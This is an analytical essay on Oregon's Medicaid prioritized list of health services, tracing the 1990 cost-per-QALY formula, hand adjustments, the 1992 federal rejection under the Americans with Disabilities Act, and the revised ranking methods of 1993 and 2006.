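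The researchers set the numbers in each choice from that student's own answers. If a student rated a condition at 0.9, curing it would gain 0.1 per person, so curing ten people should be worth as much as saving one life if the benefits last equally long. If the rating captures what the student thinks about rationing, the student should have no preference between the two.

The students strongly preferred to save lives and to treat the more severely ill. The values implied by their choices were between ten and 100,000 times as high as their earlier answers predicted. For the student in the example, that range would mean wanting between 100 and a million cures in exchange for one life. All three ways of asking failed, so the problem was not limited to rating scales.

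Economics students aren't typical citizens, but they are probably more comfortable with trade-offs than most people. The result suggests that Oregon's first list would have failed even with perfect data on costs and outcomes. People who say that a bad knee reduces their well-being by a tenth are describing their own lives, but the formula used such answers as if those people had agreed to let someone die so that ten knees could be mended.

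Asking about rationing directly did not fix the problem, because the students' rationing choices were inconsistent too. In a *person trade-off*, respondents say how many patients with one condition they would have to treat to do as much good as saving some number of lives. A treatment could come out ten times as beneficial as another in one comparison and a hundred times as beneficial in a different one. Ubel and his colleagues therefore would not recommend the method until researchers could make the answers more consistent.

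Ubel later worked with the psychologist Jonathan Baron on another explanation, the *prominence effect*, in which people choosing between options concentrate on the feature that seems most important and neglect the rest. In an earlier experiment that Baron and Ubel describe, most people preferred a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million to one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. But when similar people were asked how many lives the $55 million programme would have to save to be as attractive as the other, they usually said more than 100, which implies that the cheaper programme was the better choice. Someone reading a priority list may likewise notice how much each patient gains and overlook how many patients the money could help.

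Baron and Ubel tested this with paid online volunteers, who valued 16 treatments costing from $50 (a bandage for a sprained ankle) to $100,000 (a liver transplant). A computer ranked the treatments from each person's answers, and the volunteers then said which ones were too high or too low. In the first experiment, they had already taken cost into account in their ratings, but they still tended to move the expensive treatments up. The effect was small, with an average correlation of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and the wish to raise it, and about a third of the volunteers changed nothing.

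In the third experiment, people judged only the benefit, and the computer divided by cost, as Oregon's had. The correlation was now 0.40 when the computer used ratings and 0.43 when it used person trade-offs. Starting each line with the number of patients that $1 million would treat made no difference. So person trade-offs, which were supposed to capture people's views on rationing, produced a list that people wanted to change as much as the one based on ratings.

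The rule of rescue could still be part of the explanation. Several of the expensive treatments, such as the transplant and surgery for appendicitis, also save lives, so a volunteer who moved them up may have been ignoring cost or may have cared about rescue. Baron and Ubel accept that both could have affected the rankings.

Baron and Ubel also found a fault in the ratings. People seem to exaggerate small departures from good health, which pushes treatments for minor complaints up a list based on cost per QALY. In an earlier study they cite, people gave an average score of 92 out of 100 to a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurts about once a month, which makes the cyst one-twelfth as bad as death. When Baron and Ubel asked volunteers to decide first whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death, the ratings fell and agreed better with the changes people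 wanted in the list.

Eddy and Hadorn were therefore both largely right. The data were bad enough to make the first list fail, and a list with good data would probably still have offended people. Better studies can correct estimates of cost or duration, but they can't determine how much extra a commissioner should spend on a treatment simply because it saves a life.

### The seventeen categories

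The Commission's new method began with categories of care. Each combined a type of condition with what treatment could be expected to do for it. The commissioners ranked the categories by their importance to the individual, their importance to society and how necessary they seemed. DiPrete and Coffman list them in this order:

| Rank | Category |
|---|---|
| 1 | Acute fatal condition; treatment prevents death with full recovery |
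| 2 | Maternity care |
| 3 | Acute fatal condition; treatment prevents death without full recovery |
| 4 | Preventive care for children |
| 5 | Chronic fatal condition; treatment improves life span and quality of life |
| 6 | Reproductive services other than maternity and infertility care |
| 7 | Comfort care |
| 8 | Preventive dental care |
| 9 | Preventive care for adults of proven effectiveness |
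| 10 | Acute non-fatal condition; treatment restores previous health |
| 11 | Chronic non-fatal condition; one-time treatment improves quality of life |
| 12 | Acute non-fatal condition; treatment does not restore previous health |
| 13 | Chronic non-fatal condition; repeated treatment improves quality of life |
| 14 | Condition that clears up by itself; treatment speeds recovery |
| 15 | Infertility services |
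| 16 | Less effective preventive care for adults |
| 17 | Any condition for which treatment brings little or no improvement in quality of life |

Next, the Commission assigned every condition-treatment pair to a category. Surgery for appendicitis fits the first, since it prevents death and the patient recovers fully. A dental cap fits the tenth at best. This step alone puts the two treatments several categories apart, without anyone having to decide how many caps are worth one operation.

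In the third step, the Commission ordered the pairs within each category by net benefit, the same gain in expected well-being that the formula had used. Cost played a minor part. Finally, the commissioners moved pairs up or down the list "by hand" until the order matched their judgment as clinicians and as representatives of the people the programme would cover.

The categories reflect both the rule of rescue and the community meetings. Saving people from acute fatal illness comes first. Prevention, the value that people at the meetings mentioned most often, has four categories to itself, and comfort care ranks seventh, above every treatment for a non-fatal condition. Effectiveness also matters, because a deadly disease goes in the bottom category if treatment does almost nothing for it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that treatment of bacterial pneumonia ranked first of the 709 pairs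 and treatment of babies born without brains, or with reduced brains, ranked last.

Taken literally, an order of categories is far more rigid than a formula. Small benefits can never outweigh a big one, however many there are, whereas under cost per QALY enough of them can. Hans and Hall pointed out that such a list implies paying for heart surgery for everyone eligible before paying for a single hip replacement, however little some heart patients would gain. They thought the useful question was what mix of the two operations would produce the most health, which can't be determined from a category or from an average over all heart patients. They also noted that the new list largely ignored cost, although cost-effectiveness had been the third most frequent value at the meetings.

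The best defense of the categories is that the commissioners never meant to follow them literally. In the final review, they could move a very useful treatment up from a low category or a marginal one down from a high category, but this made the quality of the list depend on the review.

### What decided a service's rank

The Office of Technology Assessment examined the new list and found that net benefit had little effect on the order. According to its *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), the ranking ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgment, because the information on outcomes was "entirely inadequate" for a scientific ranking of all health services. This probably helps explain why correcting the survey weights, which fed into net benefit, had moved so few pairs by ten lines or more.

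The Tengs study measured how far the Commission had moved from its formula. The 1992 and 1993 lists came after Oregon revised its method to meet federal objections.

| List | Correlation with published cost-effectiveness | Correlation with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −0.08 | 0.99 |
| 1991 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 1992 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1993 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The last column shows that Oregon's cost-effectiveness data had almost no relation to the order of the list after 1990. More surprisingly, the other column shows that the list came closer to economists' measurements of cost-effectiveness after the Commission dropped its formula and stopped trying to rank services by cost-effectiveness. The correlation of 0.39 is modest, though, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the categories and how much from the hand adjustments.

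A likely reason is that the commissioners used their judgment to filter out some of the worst errors. A commissioner who saw a bizarre ranking could suspect a bad estimate and correct the ranking without knowing which number was wrong. Published studies also tend to find that effective treatments are good value, and the categories took effectiveness into account.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the list's main problem was that a single pair often included both patients with very good prospects and patients with very poor ones. CancerNetwork's *Oregon Implements Plan Using Prioritized List of Medical Services* gives an example from blood diseases, where some patients have a much better or worse prognosis than their diagnosis code suggests. Using judgment to move such a pair up or down could not fix this, because it would help one group and hurt the other. To treat the two groups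 differently, the Commission would have had to split the pair, and the Office warned that a list with enough splits might be too complicated to use.

### Did hand adjustment correct the rule or hide it?

The argument that the revision corrected the rule starts from the statute, which did not prescribe a method, so the formula was only a means to an end. When the formula ranked appendicitis beside dental caps, it was sensible to conclude that something had gone wrong, even before anyone knew whether the fault lay in the costs, the weights or the idea of cost per QALY. People often test general principles against particular cases, and sometimes they have to change the principle.

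The commissioners also had information that the formula left out, from hearings, community meetings and hundreds of specialists. Doctors and lay members had together rejected the first list. The resulting list was public, so a patient or a surgeon could look up an entry and object to it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the list, with the funding line at 587, was "not irrational or discriminatory" and seemed acceptable to Oregonians. Tengs and her colleagues' correlations also support this conclusion.

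The argument that it hid the real rule is that someone who knows a rule and the facts should be able to work out the result, or at least check it, and nobody could have done that in Oregon. The categories seemed to derive each service's position from public values, but in the last step the commissioners could override all the earlier ones. The final review also revived the charge that doctors were imposing their own values, which Nagel thought the Commission had hoped to avoid by running a survey.

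Baron and Ubel's experiments suggest what the hidden rule may have been. People who revise a list by intuition tend to favour large benefits to each patient and to neglect cost and the number of patients. If the commissioners did the same, they were overriding two values from the community meetings, cost-effectiveness and benefit to many rather than few. Baron and Ubel advise against moving items by intuition at all. They argue that anyone who doubts a ranking should repeat the procedure that produced it, with more care.

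That advice would have been hard to follow in 1990. Repeating a survey catches careless answers and misunderstood scales, but it won't recover a value, such as rescue, that the method leaves out. The study's own volunteers wanted to revise the list based on person trade-offs as much as the one based on ratings. Someone had to add the missing value, and the commissioners at least had the legal authority to do so.

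On the evidence, dropping the formula was a correction. The commissioners' individual moves are much harder to defend, because a correction needs a reason that also applies to other cases. If a commissioner moves appendicitis up because patients die within days without surgery, she should do the same for every other condition that kills as fast and responds as well to treatment. With a written reason for each move, critics could have checked whether the Commission was consistent, and the Commission could have added its most common reasons to its method. DiPrete and Coffman's explanation, that the moves reflected the commissioners' "best judgment", is too general for either purpose. The practice continued after the first list. The Health Services Commission later reported that commissioners adjusted about 75 percent of the lines by hand in the list that took effect in 1994.

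## Why did the federal government reject the list as discriminatory?

On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), refused Oregon the waiver it needed to put its list into effect. He praised much of the plan and invited Governor Barbara Roberts to submit a revised version, but he objected on legal grounds. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids public bodies to exclude people from their services because of a disability. In the letter and analysis published that day, HHS lawyers found "considerable evidence" that Oregon had ranked treatments partly on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's (HHS, 1992).

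Sullivan could not waive the ADA along with the Medicaid rules. Michael Astrue, who was the department's general counsel, explains in *Pseudoscience and the law* that section 1115 lets the Secretary waive only the requirements of the Medicaid statute. Approval would probably also have led to a lawsuit, as Sullivan wrote in a letter to the New York Times. Paul Terdal (2024), a health consumer advocate, included that letter and the original refusal in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, his submission to Oregon legislators.

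Opponents would have had a weak constitutional case. The Office of Technology Assessment had advised Congress that a state generally needs only a rational reason for limiting a welfare programme, and that saving money is enough. The Supreme Court had declined to apply a stricter test to laws that disadvantage disabled people. The case against the list therefore depended on the ADA and on an older law, section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids disability discrimination in federally funded programmes.

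### The survey and the 0.5 test

The department's lawyers first objected to the telephone survey. They argued that people without a disability systematically consider life with it worse than people who have it do, so the survey had quantified stereotypes. They cited David Hadorn, the critic of Oregon's first list, for the research behind this claim. They also cited the Commission's own report, in which the Commission acknowledged that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than others did.

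Oregon's lawyers did not dispute that the survey allowed bias into the ranking, but they argued that the effect was small. The department answered with Oregon's own calculation. When the state's analysts replaced every value from the survey with 0.5, more than 120 services, about one in six, moved at least 30 places. More than 50 moved at least 50 places, and one moved 161.

If every state between death and full health scores 0.5, a treatment gets credit for preventing death or restoring full health, but none for making an illness milder. For example, a treatment that gets patients out of bed and onto a walker has a benefit of 0.187 per patient on Oregon's weights for the two limitations, 0.560 and 0.373, but zero if both states score 0.5. The treatment for painful periods scores higher with the constant than with women's own weights. It gives a 75 percent chance of full recovery to patients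 who would otherwise all remain unwell, so its benefit is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, compared with 0.228 on the women's weights.

The test shows that the survey affected the ranking. That was enough for the department, which wanted evidence that factors forbidden by the ADA had "no effect on the list". But the test doesn't show that the survey ratings were biased, because replacing perfectly accurate ratings with 0.5 would also move many services. The Office of Technology Assessment ran a better test, substituting the ratings of people who had experienced the condition. Far fewer services moved, and only six crossed the funding line.

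The department did not accept that a small effect at the funding line would be harmless. It argued that unless Oregon paid for the whole list every year, the state could hardly show that the survey would never affect anyone's treatment. This is a fair point, because the list was designed to let the legislature move the line. Still, "no effect" is a very demanding standard for a ranking shaped by categories and hundreds of hand adjustments. In practice, Oregon could meet that standard only by ranking the services again without the survey, which is what the department told it to do.

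### Restored health as a value

The department next objected to two values from the community meetings, quality of life and ability to function, which had guided the commissioners' category ranking and hand adjustments. It argued that applying either value meant prizing restored health and independence, and therefore valuing a person without a disability more highly. It also quoted the Commission's admission that the hand adjustments had moved treatments for "severe or exacerbated conditions" to relatively unfavourable positions. The lawyers called that phrase "almost the very definition of a disability".

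The categories show most clearly what worried them. Treatment that saved someone from an acute fatal illness went into category 1 if the patient would recover fully, and into category 3 if not. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, 80 percent of the pairs in category 1 were among the first 99 lines of the 1991 list, compared with 33 percent in category 3.

This difference would have had little effect on coverage at first. In category 3, 58 of the 61 pairs were above line 500, and the legislature had funded the list down to line 587. But if a later legislature had made very deep cuts, people who would be disabled after treatment would have tended to lose life-saving care before people who would recover fully.

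The department wanted the Commission to redo the ranking without these values. Taken literally, this would have stopped the Commission from counting the main benefit of a hip replacement, which is that the patient can walk properly again. It is hard to see how that would help disabled people, who have more reason than most to want treatments that restore function.

### Livers and newborns

The other objections concerned particular lines. Oregon would have paid for a liver transplant for cirrhosis not caused by alcohol (line 366), but not for alcoholic cirrhosis (line 690). The department found no medical reason for the difference. It treated alcoholism as a disability and concluded that Oregon was refusing a transplant to people with that disability while offering it to similar patients without it.

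The department's best objection was to Oregon's exclusion of liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis. The Office of Technology Assessment had independently found that these transplants had similar success rates to those for other cirrhosis, and suggested that Oregon separate patients with hepatitis B or liver cancer instead. The department proposed that Oregon follow Medicare, the federal insurance programme for the elderly, which paid for transplants in alcoholic cirrhosis if there was evidence that the patient had enough social support to help with rehabilitation. Oregon could then judge each patient's prospects instead of excluding everyone with the diagnosis.

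The law professor Philip Peters notes in *Health Care Rationing and Disability Rights* that some court opinions appear more tolerant of plans that favour one disability over another than of plans that favour people with none. Anyone ill enough to need a new liver may count as disabled, whatever caused their liver to fail, so Oregon might have argued in court that it was only choosing between disabilities. But this legal defence would not have given Oregon a reason to refuse the transplant.

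The objection about newborns was weaker. Oregon would not have paid for line 708, life support for babies who weighed less than 500 grams and were born before 23 weeks of pregnancy, but it would have paid for the medical care of slightly larger babies, at line 22. The department wrote that this distinction raised "similar concerns" under the ADA. Unlike with the livers, though, it didn't claim that the two groups did equally well with treatment. If babies this small and premature almost never survived, Oregon had a reason to exclude them that did not depend on how disabled the survivors would be. The lawyers also didn't object to line 709, life support for babies born without brains, though that exclusion was much more obviously based on an impairment.

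A separate argument was based on the Child Abuse Amendments of 1984, which set standards for withholding treatment from medically fragile infants. That law defers to the doctor treating the baby and seems to assume that some care, including food, fluids and medication, will continue. A published list that rules out life support in advance leaves the doctor much less to decide. This would be a problem even if prejudice had not affected the ranking.

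### The rule from Alexander v. Choate

Astrue considered the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Alexander v. Choate* "virtually dispositive". Tennessee had cut the hospital days Medicaid would pay for from 20 a year to 14. Disabled patients sued under section 504, arguing that the cut would hurt them more than others because they needed more hospital care. The trial court dismissed the claim and a divided appeals court revived it, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Tennessee.

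Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion gave three reasons: the limit was neutral on its face, the patients did not allege a discriminatory motive, and disabled people had access to the same package of services as everyone else. Peters explains that the Court assumed without deciding that section 504 covers some unintended, unjustified harm, and asked whether disabled people still had "meaningful access" to the benefit.

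The department therefore told Oregon that it could consider any "content neutral" factor, such as cost, that took no account of disability and did not exclude disabled people in particular. Astrue states the rule more broadly, writing that a state must not decide who loses coverage by any test, judgment or trait that disabled people are less likely to satisfy or have. For example, he writes, a state may refuse to pay for drugs for everyone, but not just for wheelchair users.

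Oregon's list is a harder case than this example, in which nobody would defend the second policy. A 14-day limit applies to every patient, but a funding line in a list of diagnoses always denies coverage to people with some conditions and not others. Many serious conditions are disabilities, and disabled people's conditions are often harder to cure. Under Astrue's version of the rule, almost any ranking by medical benefit can therefore be challenged, while a crude cut that harms disabled people more can be lawful.

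Astrue saw part of this problem and conceded that *Choate* might be "largely an empty protection", because experts in reimbursement can find indirect ways to do what the law forbids directly. The rule may also encourage what David Eddy, quoted by Peters, called "rationing by meat ax". To cut only the least effective treatments, a state has to compare one patient's benefit with another's, which it can avoid by cutting all mental health care.

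### Does the ranking devalue disabled people?

Disability advocates objected well before Sullivan did. In December 1991 two lawyers at the National Legal Center for the Medically Dependent and Disabled, Thomas Marzen and Daniel Avila, wrote to a member of Congress about the plan. *Who gets to live?* makes the advocates' complaint that other people's perceptions of life with a disability, not medical need, would drive decisions about treatment.

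A simple calculation strengthens this complaint. Suppose two treatments each save every patient who would otherwise die, but one restores full health and the other leaves the patient using a walker, which had a weight of 0.373. Death scores 0, so the first treatment gains 1 per patient and the second gains 1 − 0.373 = 0.627. On this scale, saving 1,000 people who will recover fully is worth as much as saving about 1,595 who will need a walker. Someone who already uses a walker can reasonably take that to mean his own life is worth less.

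Defenders can answer that Oregon ranked treatments, not people. A wheelchair user and a marathon runner with appendicitis were on the same line. A low rank may also just mean that a treatment does little good. Greg Roggin (1994), in *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*, gives the example of treatable brain cancer, at line 371, and traumatic brain injury, at line 684. The injury leaves many people disabled, but if treatment at that line rarely helped them, the low rank need not reflect a low opinion of their lives.

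Peters thinks this answer works for some measures of benefit but not others. He supports using survival and success rates in proper circumstances, though he finds the arguments against them "surprisingly powerful" because people whose conditions are hard to cure will lose out. He thinks a plan that used quality-of-life judgments to rank life-sustaining care would probably violate existing disability law, since those judgments would give a disabled person's life a lower value. He still considers quality of life relevant to such care and wants a debate about when the law should allow its use.

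Scores for quality of life can also help disabled people. Peters points out that insurers already make rough judgments about which conditions deserve treatment, which leaves plenty of room for prejudice. He cites restrictions on care for AIDS and mental illness, among other examples. Careful measurement could show that some of the excluded treatments do more good than those an insurer pays for. Hadorn, whose work the department had cited against Oregon, also argued that reliable data on cost-effectiveness would help reduce suffering as far as the budget allowed.

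The philosopher Paul Menzel also took the department's complaint seriously, writing in *Oregon's Denial Disabilities and Quality of Life* (1992) that Oregon's use of quality of life had exposed the state to charges of bias that "cannot be dismissed out of hand". That does not commit him to the view that every ranking by quality of life discriminates.

The American Prospect (1993) saw the refusal as a sign of a wider rift between health reformers and the disability movement. It faulted many reformers for wrongly thinking that Social Security already provided adequately for disabled people. It also faulted some disability advocates for opposing any economic limit on services, which is hard to reconcile with a programme that has a budget. Roggin sought a compromise by proposing a balancing test for courts to use when the ADA and Oregon's law conflict.

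### How people with a condition rate it

Both sides needed to know how much people misjudge conditions they have never had. Of the 28 problems in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, using a walker had the widest gap in ratings between people who had experienced it and people who had not. The table compares it with five other problems.

| Problem | Weight: no experience | Weight: experience | Number with experience |
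|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a walker or self-controlled wheelchair | 0.385 | 0.238 | 78 |
| In bed, or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 0.564 | 0.504 | 74 |
| Trouble learning, remembering or thinking clearly | 0.375 | 0.314 | 122 |
| Trouble with drugs or alcohol | 0.460 | 0.396 | 74 |
| Needs help to eat or use the toilet | 0.104 | 0.147 | 40 |
| Bad burn over large areas of the body | 0.372 | 0.399 | 30 |

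People who had experienced a problem gave it a lower weight than people who hadn't for 24 of the 28 problems, which supports the department's claim. The last two rows are exceptions, but few people had experienced either problem, and neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the differences were modest, and the two groups ranked the problems in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.96.

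Having experienced a problem is also different from being disabled. The survey may have grouped someone who had used a walker for a month after an operation with someone who had used one for twenty years. It is good evidence that unfamiliar conditions look worse than familiar ones, but weaker evidence about how people with permanent disabilities rate their lives.

Using the weights given by people who have had a condition lowers the value of curing it but raises the value of saving the lives of people who have it. If *w* is the weight of a limitation, curing it gains *w*, and saving the life of someone who will still have it gains 1 − *w*. With the weight given by people who had never used a walker, a cure gains 0.385 and saving a life gains 0.615. With the weight given by people who had used one, a cure gains 0.238 and saving a life gains 0.762.

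The survey's bias therefore harmed disabled people when a treatment could save their lives and helped them when it could cure the disability. The department mentioned only the harm. Using disabled people's own ratings would reduce that harm but not end it, because saving a disabled person's life would still count for 0.762 instead of 1. Saving that life counts for less whenever *w* is above zero, but if *w* is zero, curing the disability counts for nothing.

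### Principle or politics?

Sullivan refused the waiver exactly three months before a presidential election. His letter to the governor reminded her that President Bush had "worked so hard to enact" the law's protections, and he used nearly the same words in the New York Times. The Clinton administration approved a revised plan two months after taking office. Alexander Capron put the obvious suspicion in the title of an article, *Oregon's Disability: Principles or Politics?*

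Roberts complained that the department had raised legal concerns without giving Oregon a chance to answer them. She also pointed out that the plan would not apply to aged, blind and disabled people until 1993. Sullivan replied, in a letter that Terdal reprints, that Oregon's lawyers had conferred repeatedly with his department and had twice submitted written opinions on the ADA. He said the delay covered only people on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit, and that the list would have applied to others with disabilities immediately. He also denied that disability groups widely supported the plan, saying many had written to him with strong objections.

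The election may well have affected the timing and tone of the refusal, but it doesn't explain the objection itself, which outlasted the Bush administration. Roggin notes that the Clinton administration approved the plan only on condition that Oregon make further changes to its ranking process. In its 2022 *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services*, the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, objected to Oregon's continued use of QALYs.

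### When may a law overrule a value the public has endorsed?

The department had told Oregon to disregard two values that its citizens had ranked near the top. But the ADA also had a democratic basis, since the elected representatives who passed it answered to far more people than the 1,048 who had attended Oregon's meetings. A law against discrimination also has to apply when a prejudice is sincere and popular, because otherwise it would protect disabled people only from opinions that few people held.

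The philosopher Dan Brock (1995) writes in *Justice and the ADA* that the saying that we should judge a society by how it treats its worst-off members may be about virtues such as compassion and charity, or about justice. Oregonians had placed community compassion tenth among their thirteen values, as something to weigh against the others. But if disabled people have a claim of justice to equal treatment, how much that claim counts cannot depend on how often people mentioned it at a meeting.

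A law has good grounds to overrule a public value that makes one person's survival count for less than another's. The same is true of a value that rests on a mistake about how other people live, although better information might be enough to correct the mistake. The wish to be able to walk again is different, because many disabled people share it, and a commission that ignores it may fail the people the law is meant to protect.

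Oregon's scale could not satisfy both claims because it used the same weight to value a cure and to discount a life. A commission could separate these two uses by counting every life saved equally and using gains in function only to compare treatments that don't save lives. It would still have to decide how many hip repairs are worth one life, but it would not have to treat some survivors as worth less than others. The department's instruction to redo the ranking without considering ability to function would have ruled out even this approach.

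## What did Oregon change to meet the disability law?

Oregon submitted a revised plan on 13 November 1992, ten days after President Bush lost the election, and his administration left the decision to its successor. On 19 March 1993 the Clinton administration approved the plan on condition that Oregon change its ranking method once more. The Commission finished the new list a month later.

### The revisions of 1992 and 1993

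For the November version, the Commission dropped the telephone survey and the two community values that the department had objected to, quality of life and ability to function. Medical experts estimated patients' chances of dying and of recovering without symptoms, with and without treatment. According to Roggin, the Commission first ranked the pairs by how well treatment prevented death. It broke ties by how well treatment returned patients to a symptom-free state, and any remaining ties by cost, with the cheaper treatment first.

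The commissioners still moved lines by hand, but now in blocks of 25. For example, they put maternity care in lines 50 to 74. They then re-sorted the lines within each block by the same three tests. They also wrote down some of their reasons. One was that prevention should come before cure, so they ranked treatment of precancerous changes in the cervix above treatment of cervical cancer.

The new list had 688 pairs, of which the legislature agreed to fund 568. A single line, 132, now covered liver transplants for cirrhosis of any cause, but excluded patients who kept up the habit that had ruined their first liver. Line 40 covered all babies under 2,500 grams. The Commission also grouped cerebral palsy, the nerve disease ALS and similar conditions into one line for symptom relief, line 152, far above the funding cutoff.

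The federal approval waived nine requirements of the Medicaid statute. According to Astrue, one waiver let Oregon provide services that Medicaid had historically treated as medically necessary only to people with specified conditions. In return, Oregon had to accept 29 terms. The first removed the symptom-free test from the method, on the ground that some disabled people can never become symptom-free. Oregon had partly anticipated this objection by defining "symptom-free" as a return to the patient's health before the illness, so a wheelchair user who recovered fully from pneumonia would have counted as a complete success. But this definition did not help people whose disability was itself the condition being treated, such as someone with severe arthritis whose pain could be reduced but not eliminated.

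Another term required providers to check whether a patient had a qualifying condition before refusing treatment. If the patient had none, providers still had to provide treatment when its likely outcome was comparable to that of a funded condition-treatment pair. Oregon also had to rank infertility services by factors unrelated to disability and get federal approval for every later revision of the list.

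Donna Shalala, the new Secretary of Health and Human Services, said Oregon had "significantly modified" its proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care*. Kitzhaber, however, writes that there had been "no changes" to the plan. He is right about its structure, since Oregon still meant to cover everyone below the poverty level and to pay only for services above a line on the list. But the ranking method had changed a great deal, and people with alcoholic cirrhosis could now get a transplant. The changes didn't satisfy the plan's opponents, and 71 national disability and other advocacy groups had written to President Clinton to oppose it, according to Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993).

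### Fairer and harder to trace

Without the symptom-free test, the computer could sort treatments only by how well they prevented death and what they cost. Treatments for conditions that never kill all tied on preventing death, so the computer ranked them from cheapest to most expensive. A dental cap would have come above a hip replacement. The commissioners had rejected the 1990 formula because it ranked cheap treatments of minor conditions too high, even though that formula counted how much good each treatment did.

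The commissioners moved about 75 percent of the lines by hand. DiPrete and Coffman explain that federal lawyers had ruled out most objective measures of outcome, and that "the subjective collective judgment of the Commissioners became more of a factor". Many of the values Oregonians had expressed in the meetings, the hearings and even the survey now influenced the list only through that judgment.

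DiPrete and Coffman write that Washington allowed only two objective factors, prevention of death and cost. The documents suggest that Oregon had more choice. The federal analysis of August 1992, which Terdal reprints, gave those factors as examples and allowed any other factor that took no account of disability and did not exclude disabled people in particular. The 1993 terms let commissioners consider medical effectiveness when they moved lines, so they could have written a rule for how far an effective treatment should rise. But Washington had objected to two of their measures of recovery in less than eight months, so they had reason to be cautious about proposing a third.

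The new list was fairer in at least one important way because it counted every prevented death equally, whatever the survivor's condition. The 1991 categories had ranked life-saving treatment that left people disabled below life-saving treatment that restored them to full health.

Any influence the survey still had was much harder to trace. In 1992 federal lawyers could show that the survey mattered by pointing to how many lines moved when analysts replaced its numbers with 0.5. Nobody could run that test on a commissioner's judgment. If values from the survey still influenced the commissioners, as DiPrete and Coffman's account implies, any prejudice in the survey may have influenced them too. There's no direct evidence of this, but disabled Oregonians who suspected it had no numbers to check.

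### The 2006 formula

The Commission started work on a new method in December 2005, and the resulting list took effect on 1 January 2008. The Commission wanted to give more priority to preventing disease and managing chronic illness, so that patients would get care before they reached a crisis. A task force found support for this change in four sets of public forums held since 1990 and in regular surveys by Oregon Health Decisions.

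The framework has nine weighted categories. The weights and examples in the table come from the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013). The last column shows the highest score the formula allows in each category.

| Category | Weight | Example | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maternity and newborn care | 100 | Prenatal care | 12,500 |
| 2. Primary and secondary prevention | 95 | Immunisation | 11,875 |
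| 3. Chronic disease management | 75 | Medical therapy for asthma | 9,375 |
| 4. Reproductive services | 70 | Contraception | 8,750 |
| 5. Comfort care | 65 | Hospice care | 8,125 |
| 6. Fatal conditions, treatment aims to modify or cure the disease | 40 | Surgery for appendicitis | 6,000 |
| 7. Nonfatal conditions, treatment aims to modify or cure the disease | 20 | Treatment of closed fractures | 3,000 |
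| 8. Conditions that clear up by themselves | 5 | Medical therapy for nappy rash | 625 |
| 9. Inconsequential care | 1 | Medical therapy for viral warts | 125 |

Doctors then score each line on its impact:

- healthy life, from 0 to 10
- suffering, including the effect on the patient's family, from 0 to 5
- effects on other people, such as the spread of untreated tuberculosis, from 0 to 5
- the vulnerability of the people affected, from 0 to 5
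- prevention of complications, from 0 to 5, in categories 6 and 7 only

They also score the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 5 and estimate, from 0 to 1, how often patients with the diagnosis need medical services at all. The formula is

score = category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need for services

and the line with the highest score comes first. The Commission breaks ties by net cost.

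Somnath Saha, a physician who chaired the Commission, explained the multiplication in the National Academies' *Priority Setting and Value-Based Insurance Design*. A terrible illness scores zero if its treatment is useless, because the formula multiplies by the treatment's effectiveness. The need for services lowers the score of conditions such as a sprained ankle, which most people can look after at home. The Commission left cost out of the main formula because it had little reliable information about the cost of leaving a condition untreated and often had to guess.

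The next table works through three lines with the state's published scores. The scores for appendicitis are illustrative and don't come from the state.

| | Schizophrenia | Type 2 diabetes | Mild sprain | Appendicitis (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy life | 8 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Suffering | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Effects on others | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vulnerability | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Complications prevented | – | – | – | 2 |
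| Total impact | 16 | 11 | 2 | 16 |
| Effectiveness | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Need for services | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Score before weighting | 48 | 44 | 0.4 | 80 |
| Category weight | 75 | 75 | 5 | 40 |
| Final score | 3,600 | 3,300 | 2 | 3,200 |

Before weighting, surgery for appendicitis scores almost twice as high as treatment for diabetes. After weighting, diabetes scores higher because its category has a weight of 75, while the category for appendicitis has a weight of 40. A treatment for a nonfatal condition in category 7 can't score more than 3,000 even with full marks on everything, so only a hand adjustment could put it above diabetes.

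This nearly reverses the order of 1991, when treatments that saved people from acute fatal illness and restored them to health came first. The top 12 lines now include maternity care, contraception and help with quitting tobacco, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*. In practice the reversal had very little effect on patients' coverage. DiPrete and Coffman expected almost the same services to go unfunded if the legislature kept funding at the same level. The new order would matter only if a legislature made very deep cuts. Appendicitis surgery could then lose its funding before help with quitting smoking did.

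The new method is far easier to follow than the one it replaced. The commissioners moved fewer than 5 percent of the lines by hand, and they published the scores. Readers can see, for instance, that schizophrenia got 0 for vulnerability and diabetes got 2, although the measure is supposed to favour people with debilitating illnesses. Giving schizophrenia a 2 as well would raise its overall score to 4,050. Saha accepted that people could "quibble with every single line", because no panel of experts had reviewed each score, but he thought the gain in transparency made up for the loss of rigour.

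But the formula removed less judgment than the fall from 75 percent to 5 suggests. According to the Health Services Commission, a workgroup of its members chose to weight the categories because this put the lines in an appropriate order in most cases. So the commissioners were largely choosing nine numbers that would reproduce their own judgment. That is still better than moving hundreds of lines, since the same nine numbers apply to everyone and a critic can ask why chronic disease gets 75 and fatal disease 40. The public forums supported more emphasis on prevention, but that support doesn't determine how much weight prevention should get.

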